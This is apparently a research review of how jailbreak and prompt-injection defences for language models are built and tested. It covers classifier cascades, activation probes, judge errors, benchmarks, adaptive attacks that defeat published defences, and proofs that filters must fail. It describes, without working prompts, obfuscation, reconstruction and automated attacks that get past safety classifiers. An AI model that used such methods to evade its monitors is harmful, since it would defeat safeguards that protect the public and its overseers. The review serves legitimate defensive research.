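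Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial protection might achieve. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. They offered this only as an illustration, since it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. In their own test, more than 30 reports contained successful attacks on the easiest question, compared with four on the hardest. An attacker can also try again after a refusal.

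### Reading the whole exchange

The two classifiers of 2025 worked separately, and the output classifier never saw the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploited this design. In reconstruction attacks, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material. In obfuscation attacks, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

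These attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that degrade the answers less.

They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then reads the prompt and response together, a batch of tokens at a time. It needed no special training, since the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the system cost 50% more to run.

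To reduce compute, they put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. It reads every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. Its threshold can be low because an alarm leads only to a second check. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so together they use about 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange. Newer models and more efficient software reduced this further.

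The next step was to replace the small classifier with one that costs almost nothing.

### Activation probes

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes anyway. If ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, the probe calculates

z_t = w · ψ_t + b,

and turns z_t into a probability between zero and one. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the main model unchanged. Kadali and Papalexakis trained a separate classifier on each layer to find out where jailbreaks leave a trace. Cunningham and colleagues instead joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list.

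By one estimate for a typical case, an activation probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The main difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. A harmful exchange may begin with the same polite introduction as a harmless one. If the training penalised errors equally at every position, the probe would learn to give the introduction a 50% chance of being harmful.

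Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not cause an alarm. They also weighted the error at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_k), summed over all positions k,

where z̄ is the averaged score. Suppose an exchange has only two positions, with scores of −4 and 2. The weights are then about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can call the introduction harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm receives a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. Attacks succeeded least often when the researchers used both changes, and most often when they used neither.

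Researchers tested activation probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used in training. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the all-layer probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

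Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked much better than either alone. It also worked better than combining the two separate classifiers, whose scores were more correlated. The probe apparently picks up signals that a model reading only the text misses. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the test data, which favours the combinations, but an equal mixture of the probe and the larger classifier did almost as well.

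The test used a fixed set of attacks, written by people who were not trying to beat a probe. It therefore shows that the probe can recognise attacks from new people, but not that it can withstand attacks aimed at it. To test that, the researchers needed people to attack the complete system.

### The 2026 system under attack

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the decision depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%.

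Human attackers tested this system and the three before it with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table gives the compute each system uses relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
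|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

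The reduction in compute is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance of a gap at least this large in the final system's favour. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison is also uncertain because the questions, rewards and protected models changed between tests.

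Whether a universal jailbreak is found depends on who is looking. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from reading whole exchanges or from the probe. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. A 0.05% rate still means 500 refusals per million requests. If ten of those million were harmful and the system caught them all, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes.

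### The safety margin

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at some kinds of biological research. According to Anthropic, the classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% reported in 2025, because a session can contain many requests.

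According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin works by lowering the threshold. Suppose disguising a harmful request can reduce its score by at most r. If the plain request would score t, a detector with threshold t can miss the disguised version. Lowering the threshold to t − r catches it, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between t − r and t. The margin resembles a certified radius, except that nobody has proved how far a disguise can lower the score.

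A margin also limits what an attacker gains by barely getting past the classifier, because the jailbreak may unlock only requests in the margin, which are probably harmless.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that could serve either security professionals or criminals, such as testing a network by breaking into it. Low-risk uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these but blocked a large fraction. The classifiers also sometimes block benign uses by mistake, such as debugging, installing security patches and analysing logs.

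The margin initially covered almost all of biology, so a student's question about cells or a patient's question about a blood test could trigger the classifier.

When the system blocks a request, it passes the request to a weaker Claude model and tells the user, so the user still gets an answer. This makes false alarms less harmful, though they still do some harm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives one measure of that harm, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, scored 60.9%.

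Users also cannot complain about interventions they do not see. Fable 5 at first limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later made the safeguard visible and apologised. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

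### Retraining after a new attack

A provider that finds a new jailbreak can retrain the detector on it. A handful of examples won't teach a classifier the general pattern, but a language model can write many variations on them and apply the same technique to other requests. The method of Sharma and colleagues already includes tools for doing this. They found that classifiers trained with more data and more kinds of variation caught more attacks at the same false positive rate.

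Researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which led to US export controls and the model's suspension in June 2026. Within weeks of the report, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% applies only to that technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would handle a different attack by the same people. Testing only the known attack may make retraining look more effective than it is. A fair test would also include related attacks excluded from the training data, with the false positive rate held constant.

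Retraining cannot fix every weakness in a classifier. If a response is harmful only in combination with the prompt, a classifier without access to the prompt lacks the information to detect the harm, no matter how many examples it is trained on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had to change the classifier's input.

### Narrowing the margin

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained it. The company's announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reports that this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about health and schoolwork now reached Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still did not. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and ambiguous requests. The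 announcement gives no detection rates from before and after the change, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

Anthropic changed its cybersecurity classifiers in September with the release of Fable 5.1. It says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, but elsewhere in the same announcement it describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, because part of the reduction came from a new policy that allowed the model to look for software flaws. The old classifier had correctly blocked some of those requests under the old policy, so they were not false positives.

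Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says that the model's classifier has a wider safety margin, because the model is more capable, yet produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. This is partly because the document counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block it. Harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose are therefore left out, even though the user is refused either way. The safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

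The version for general use keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, with looser safeguards for organisations that apply for access. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same request, so checking who the user is gives the provider information that no classifier can find in the text.

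### Monitoring across requests

Every detector described so far examines one exchange or conversation. An attacker can divide a harmful project into separate conversations, or keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The provider has to look at many requests from the same user to notice either tactic.

Counting alarms per account also makes the base-rate problem much smaller. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests to a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate will set off one false alarm on average. If the alarms are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against a detector with a 99% detection rate will set off about 990 alarms. The provider can then review or close the account, even though a single alarm would have been poor evidence.

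False alarms are correlated within accounts, because a toxicologist or a security engineer may trigger the same classifier every day. The accounts with the most alarms will therefore include many legitimate specialists. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities have used thousands of fake accounts.

Still, monitoring can make a rare weakness much harder to exploit. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system of Cunningham and colleagues and found only one high-risk vulnerability. A provider that watched for repeated alarms might have stopped many of these attackers early. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can intervene before anyone uses them at scale.

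This kind of monitoring requires the provider to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests. This included traffic from business customers, some of whom had relied on the company to keep nothing. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which businesses store the data on infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, which presumably makes such attacks harder to find.

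## Testing defences with judges and adaptive attackers

Testing a defence requires attacking it and then judging which attacks succeeded. Judges make mistakes, and these matter most when the defence is good and real successes are rare. Attacks that aren't adapted to the defence can make it look far stronger than it is.

### How judge errors change the success rate

Suppose that an attack truly succeeds in a share α of attempts. The judge recognises some of these successes, and the share it recognises is its true positive rate (TPR). It also counts some failed attempts as successes, and the share of failures it gets wrong is its false positive rate (FPR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that the judge will report on average:

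measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If 2% of attempts succeed and the judge catches 90% of them but also counts 5% of failed attempts as successes, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes are errors.

The same judge would understate a high rate, giving 73% when the true rate is 80%. Errors at low rates matter more for research on defences. If a better defence cut the true rate from 2% to 0.2%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.2%, making a tenfold improvement look minor.

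Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The estimated attack success rate is very sensitive to the judge's false positive rate (FPR). If the measured success rate is 6.7%, an FPR of 4% implies that 3.1% of attempts succeeded, while an FPR of 6% implies 0.8%. People would have to label roughly 1,800 failed attempts to estimate an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point.

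A judge's errors can also differ from one model to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet it reports a success rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it tends to overcount successes on the first and undercount them on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful but rarely made that error on other models.

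### How accurate judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier found 97% of the successful jailbreaks, and 84% of the successes it reported were real. Successes reported by three general chat models were about as likely to be real, but the models found only 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks. On the same responses, the classifier would therefore report a success rate more than ten times as high as the weakest chat model would.

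Xu and colleagues got better results from a judge in which several language-model agents assess a response from different angles. The overall attack success rate based on its labels differed from the rate based on human labels by 0.34 percentage points, compared with 8.33 for Llama Guard and 11.66 for a chat model that answered yes or no. The multi-agent judge also agreed closely with people on individual responses, which matters because a judge that misses ten successful attacks and wrongly counts ten failed ones still gets the total right. It used about 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard.

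*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that judges do only slightly better than chance on responses from attacked models. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One automated judge flagged responses as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. The researchers also tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

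The result means that the successes judges report can include many mistakes. It does not mean that judges get half of all responses wrong, because this procedure leaves out ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognise. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%, although its text gives 22% as the share of harmless responses.

Some attacks select for the judge's mistakes, even if nobody intended this. Repeated sampling accumulates false positives along with real successes, and one attack in the study used a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts, which favours prompts that produce false positives.

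To correct for this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. In the earlier example, precision is 27% and the corrected rate is 1.8%. The true rate is 0.2 points higher because the judge missed some successes. The precision has to come from the test in question. With the same two error rates, it would be 95% if half the attempts succeeded, so a figure from a balanced set of examples would barely correct a low success rate.

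### Responses that comply without helping

Even people can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model refuses, but it gives little information about how useful the response would be to an attacker.

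StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) provides a set of harmful requests and a judge that assesses how specific and convincing a response is, as well as whether the model refused. By this standard, many responses that earlier judges had counted as jailbreaks were of little use.

Nikolić and colleagues (2025) coined the term "jailbreak tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it answers under attack. Researchers cannot safely check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so Nikolić's team trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. The models answered, but often less accurately than they would have without the attack. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same kind of loss in Claude Opus 4's science scores.

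The definition of a successful attack can change a result by a factor of ten. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open models and used a language model as a judge to classify the responses. The judge rated 2.6% of them harmful. Also counting responses with incomplete or heavily qualified harmful content raised the rate to 29.1%.

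### When the judge changes the ranking

A biased judge could still be useful for comparing models if its bias were the same for all of them. Niloy and Rahaman tested this by scoring the same responses with a second judge, which counted an attack as successful if the response was longer than 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The table gives each model's attack success rate under this rule and under the two definitions used with the language-model judge.

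| Model | Refusal phrases | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models under the refusal-phrase judge and the least vulnerable under the strictest definition of success. Much of the difference arose because the judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones. As a result, the judge counted at least 49 refusals as successful attacks. Without these errors, the model's attack success rate would have been about 21%.

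The language-model judge is not a reliable standard either. It was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and it was Phi-4, one of the models being tested. The researchers had not yet checked it properly against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The table is good evidence that the choice of judge can change a ranking, but it does not reliably show which of these models is safest.

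### Standard benchmarks and what they leave open

Until 2024, most research teams chose their own requests, attacks and judges, which made their results hard to compare. HarmBench (2024) introduced a common set of 510 harmful behaviours, along with 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench (2024) offers a smaller set of 100 harmful goals. Both are still widely used, partly because new results on them are easier to compare with old ones.

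Attacks tested on the same list of requests can still get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for the gradient-guided suffix search. The paper's method sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the suffix search got only one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance of at least one harmful response among 392.

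They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. Drawing 50 responses to each request, with tokens sampled more randomly than usual, succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison on the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, though under a different judge. A new attack that needs many tries should therefore have to outperform repeated plain requests, not just a single one.

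Luo and Han (2026) make this comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* by giving every attack in a group the same number of queries. On Vicuna, repeating the plain request up to 80 times worked for 98% of goals, more than any of the four attacks that used another model to write prompts. Across six models, however, plain repetition averaged 37%, while the best of those attacks averaged 76%.

The test requests can also be flawed, because answering a harmless one is not a safety failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about dating apps and subscription websites in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They considered only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

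The Security Cube, a 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers 13 attacks and ten models. Its measures include the attacks' success rate, cost and consistency. On average, the attacks succeeded least on o1-mini (16.8%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.6%), though one attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini. Newer models were not always more robust. The average success rate on Qwen3 235B, from 2025, was 61.8%, almost the same as on Mistral 7B, from 2023.

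Because HarmBench has been public since 2024, developers may have trained newer models on its requests. Xu and colleagues ran two more experiments and concluded that such training could not explain all the improvement.

### The same attack under another system prompt

Benchmarks usually test a model with a fixed, often empty system prompt, but applications give models varied instructions about tone and role. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether such instructions affect robustness. They prepared attack prompts against seven older open models in the default condition, then resent them with a system prompt describing one of five personality types. None of the descriptions mentioned safety, and plain harmful requests failed under all of them.

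One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests in the default condition and 58% under one of the personality descriptions. For a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a personality description instead lowered the success rate from 54% to 2%. Everyday role descriptions that users had shared online, such as tutor or engineer, changed the success rate of an attack on Llama 2 13B by −10 to +50 percentage points.

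Park and colleagues stress that for 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality description gave a higher success rate than the default. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all six conditions were equivalent, at least one of the five alternatives would beat the default by chance in about 17 or 18 of the 21 pairs. The largest changes are much harder to explain by chance, since 2% and 58% correspond to 1 and 29 of 50 requests.

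The same description in a system prompt could raise the success of one attack and lower that of another, so developers cannot solve the problem by avoiding a few risky instructions. A test of a deployed product needs to use that product's own system prompt. A model that many businesses will build on needs to be tested with more than one system prompt.

### Testing defences separately and together

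Xu and colleagues also tested five defences on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows how much each defence reduced the success rate of PAIR and of a multi-turn attack, where 100% would mean that no attack succeeded. The last column shows the delay each defence added.

| Defence | PAIR, Mistral | PAIR, Llama 3 | Multi-turn, Mistral | Multi-turn, Llama 3 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 15% | 78% | 15% | 62% | 1.4 s |
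| Llama Guard | 25% | 0% | 21% | 52% | 0.8 s |
| Classifier that reads activations | 96% | 97% | 32% | 46% | 3.2 s |
| Rewriting the response | 12% | 15% | 65% | 2% | 29.7 s |
| Circuit breakers | 47% | 76% | 63% | 24% | 0.2 s |

The classifier that reads activations did best overall. On both models, it prevented at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks, but it was much weaker against the multi-turn attack and requests in other languages. The safety reminder's effect depended heavily on the model. It prevented 94% of otherwise successful persuasion attempts on Llama 3 but 1% on Mistral. A developer could easily choose a defence that works in a published test but fails on their own model.

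Since defences have different weaknesses, combining them should help. Luo and Han tested 15 defences that screen the prompt, modify it or screen the response, separately and then together. They started with 19 attacks and kept five that worked well on undefended models. The best single defence reduced the success of these five by 80% on average. The most secure combination, made up of two prompt filters, a safety reminder and three response filters, reduced their success by 97%. A combination of two small prompt filters reduced it by 87% without a measurable delay.

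The combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reductions of 85% to 100%. But the most secure combination made GPT-5.4 mini refuse 19 of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, none of which the model had refused without it. The model's score on a general test of response quality rose slightly, so that test alone would not have revealed the added refusals.

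Luo and Han chose their attacks using undefended models, and they note that they may have missed attacks that target a particular defence. They argue that choosing attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking, and that trying every attack on every defence would take too many resources. Their results are therefore a fair comparison of defences against known attacks, but don't show how a combination of defences would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

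### Attacks designed for the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported the results of studying 12 published defences and attacking each with whichever methods seemed most likely to work. Most of the defences had previously reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, more than 90% of the new attacks succeeded.

The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient methods adjust the tokens of a prompt, as in the suffix search. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes prompts and receives the defended system's responses, along with a score that the researchers use to update the attacking model's weights. Search methods keep a pool of promising prompts and have a language model produce variations on them. The fourth family is attacks by humans, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. All four families repeat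 a cycle of proposing prompts, scoring them, selecting the best and using the results to propose new ones.

Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. One, called RPO, adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 98% of harmful requests and the gradient method on 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other, circuit breakers. Circuit breakers had reduced successful attacks by between 23% and 100% in the Security Cube, where nobody had adapted the attacks to them.

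Scores from an automated safety classifier partly guided both of these attacks, so the attacks could have fooled the classifier without obtaining anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen in another experiment, in which the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase. They checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

The other ten defences protect against prompt injection, so an attack succeeds if the system acts on the planted instructions.

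| Defence | Approach | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test phrase | every case tested |
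| MELON | Hidden second run of the model | 95% |

The figures for the four detectors are for systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded less often, at 49% against PIGuard and 56% against Model Armor. But results from a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every ready-made attack in the benchmark, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

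Attackers can do better when they know how a defence works. Against MELON, attackers who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

The contest involved only prompt injection. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75% of them, and two others who attempted them all scored lower than the search.

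The main result is thus much stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, where it rests on two defences. Neither was a layered system of classifiers like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested. The more general lesson for jailbreak research is about how to test defences, since the near-zero success rate of old attacks against these defences did not predict the success rate of new ones.

### Whether such attackers are realistic

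One could object that few real attackers resemble the ones in this study. They rarely have a technical description of the defence or a large compute budget, and a provider may close their accounts after repeated alarms. A defence that fails such a test might still stop nearly all real attackers.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power so that the tester's own limits don't affect the result. They leave it to future work to find out how little computing power such attacks could use.

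Their own figures suggest that the attacks did not need unlimited resources. The search could make at most 800 queries in each scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. In all but one combination of model and defence, half of the successful searches needed fewer than 100 queries.

The objection is stronger for detectors. The search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide, and nobody blocked the attacker after dozens of failures. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They tested each detector alone, but a provider also needs to know how much effort an attack on the whole system takes, for instance in hours of expert work. That effort may be an unreliable protection, however. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that automated methods can generate universal jailbreaks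 even against strongly defended systems.

### What a convincing test should report

A success rate has little meaning without the attacker's budget. Testers should state how many queries the attacker made for each request, how much computation the attack used, and whether a request counted as a success if only one of many tries worked. They should also try the plain requests the same number of times, so that readers can see how much the attack adds.

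Testers should also state what the attacker could see, including any scores from a detector, and whether the attacker knew about the defence. If the attacks were not adapted to the defence, the result applies only to attackers who don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also ask researchers to release the defence in a form that others can easily attack.

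Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each kind of attack. When successes are rare, people can check every response the judge flags as a success. In the example with a measured rate of 6.7%, 1,000 attempts would give them 67 responses to read, of which about 18 would be real successes. The other 933 would include about two successes that the judge missed, and people would need to read a sample of those responses to estimate that number.

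Finally, a test should report how many harmless requests the defence refuses, at the same settings that produced the success rate. The 250 requests that Luo and Han used are deliberately borderline, so a refusal rate of 8% on them can't be compared with a rate for ordinary traffic. If the model carries out tasks, testers can also count how many it still completes with the defence running. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard resisted the search better than the other detectors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks when PIGuard was screening its inputs, compared with 74% without it.

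## What filters provably cannot do

Testers can show that a defence fails, or that they have not beaten it yet. Some theorists have instead sought proofs that every defence of a certain kind must fail against some attack. Their results cover safety training, filters that judge what a text means, and filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Each result rests on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

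### Raising a small probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability the model assigns to a text, and P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the bad and good sources. The weight of the bad source before any prompt is α, which safety training makes small.

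A prompt s changes the weights, because it is evidence about which source is producing the text. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of the bad source = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

The attacker therefore needs a prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊. Wolf and colleagues get one by sampling sentences from P₋. They assume that the two sources differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least β per sentence on average, so each sentence typically multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and the weight of P₋ reaches 77% after three sentences and 99.8% after four.

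If γ is the worst average score that the bad source is sure to reach on some scale of behaviour, the theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model to within ε of γ, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The prompt's length depends on α only through its logarithm, so making the bad source a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences to the prompt in the example. The prompt gets shorter as β grows, so a behaviour is easier to bring out when it is easier to tell apart from the rest.

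Other measures make the prompt needed for a jailbreak longer, but a jailbreak remains possible. Protective instructions at the start of the conversation add a length proportional to theirs. The model's earlier refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer samples n responses and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt has to be (log n)/β sentences longer, which is about 1.4 sentences for a thousand responses when β is 5.

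Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they substituted a second copy trained to behave badly. Their estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the chat model behave badly, and it did so at about that length. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not giving out dangerous instructions. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make a behaviour both rarer and easier to single out.

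The theorem assumes that the model contains a bad source, not just that it has a small chance of giving a bad answer. This source must keep behaving badly on average after every possible prompt and stay distinguishable from the good source however long the text becomes. A model that sometimes starts a harmful answer and then recovers may contain no such source, so training a model to persist in refusing could undermine the assumption. The prompts in the proof also consist of bad behaviour, which a separate detector might easily recognise.

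Finally, the theorem covers only models that nobody adjusts while they run. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, adding a suitable vector to the activations can guarantee good behaviour. Alignment improves in proportion to the size of the vector and helpfulness falls with its square, so small adjustments improve alignment with relatively little loss of helpfulness.

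### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters outside the model. It first argues that no filter can correctly identify which programs written by a model are harmful in every case. Whether a program will ever do something harmful is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. To see why, take any computation and write a program that runs it first and does harm only if the computation finishes. A perfect filter for harmful programs could then tell whether any given computation finishes, but this is the halting problem, which is known to be undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

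*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter without errors exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. For example, a filter can recognize a list of banned phrases without error, but no filter can do the same for false statements of arithmetic. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that a rulebook of n bits cannot certify every compliant plan of n bits.

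Real outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many forbidden texts, and a perfect filter exists in principle as a list of them. However, the list would be far too long to write down, and Amer and colleagues prove that no general method produces the right filter for every length. Glukhov and colleagues concede that undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

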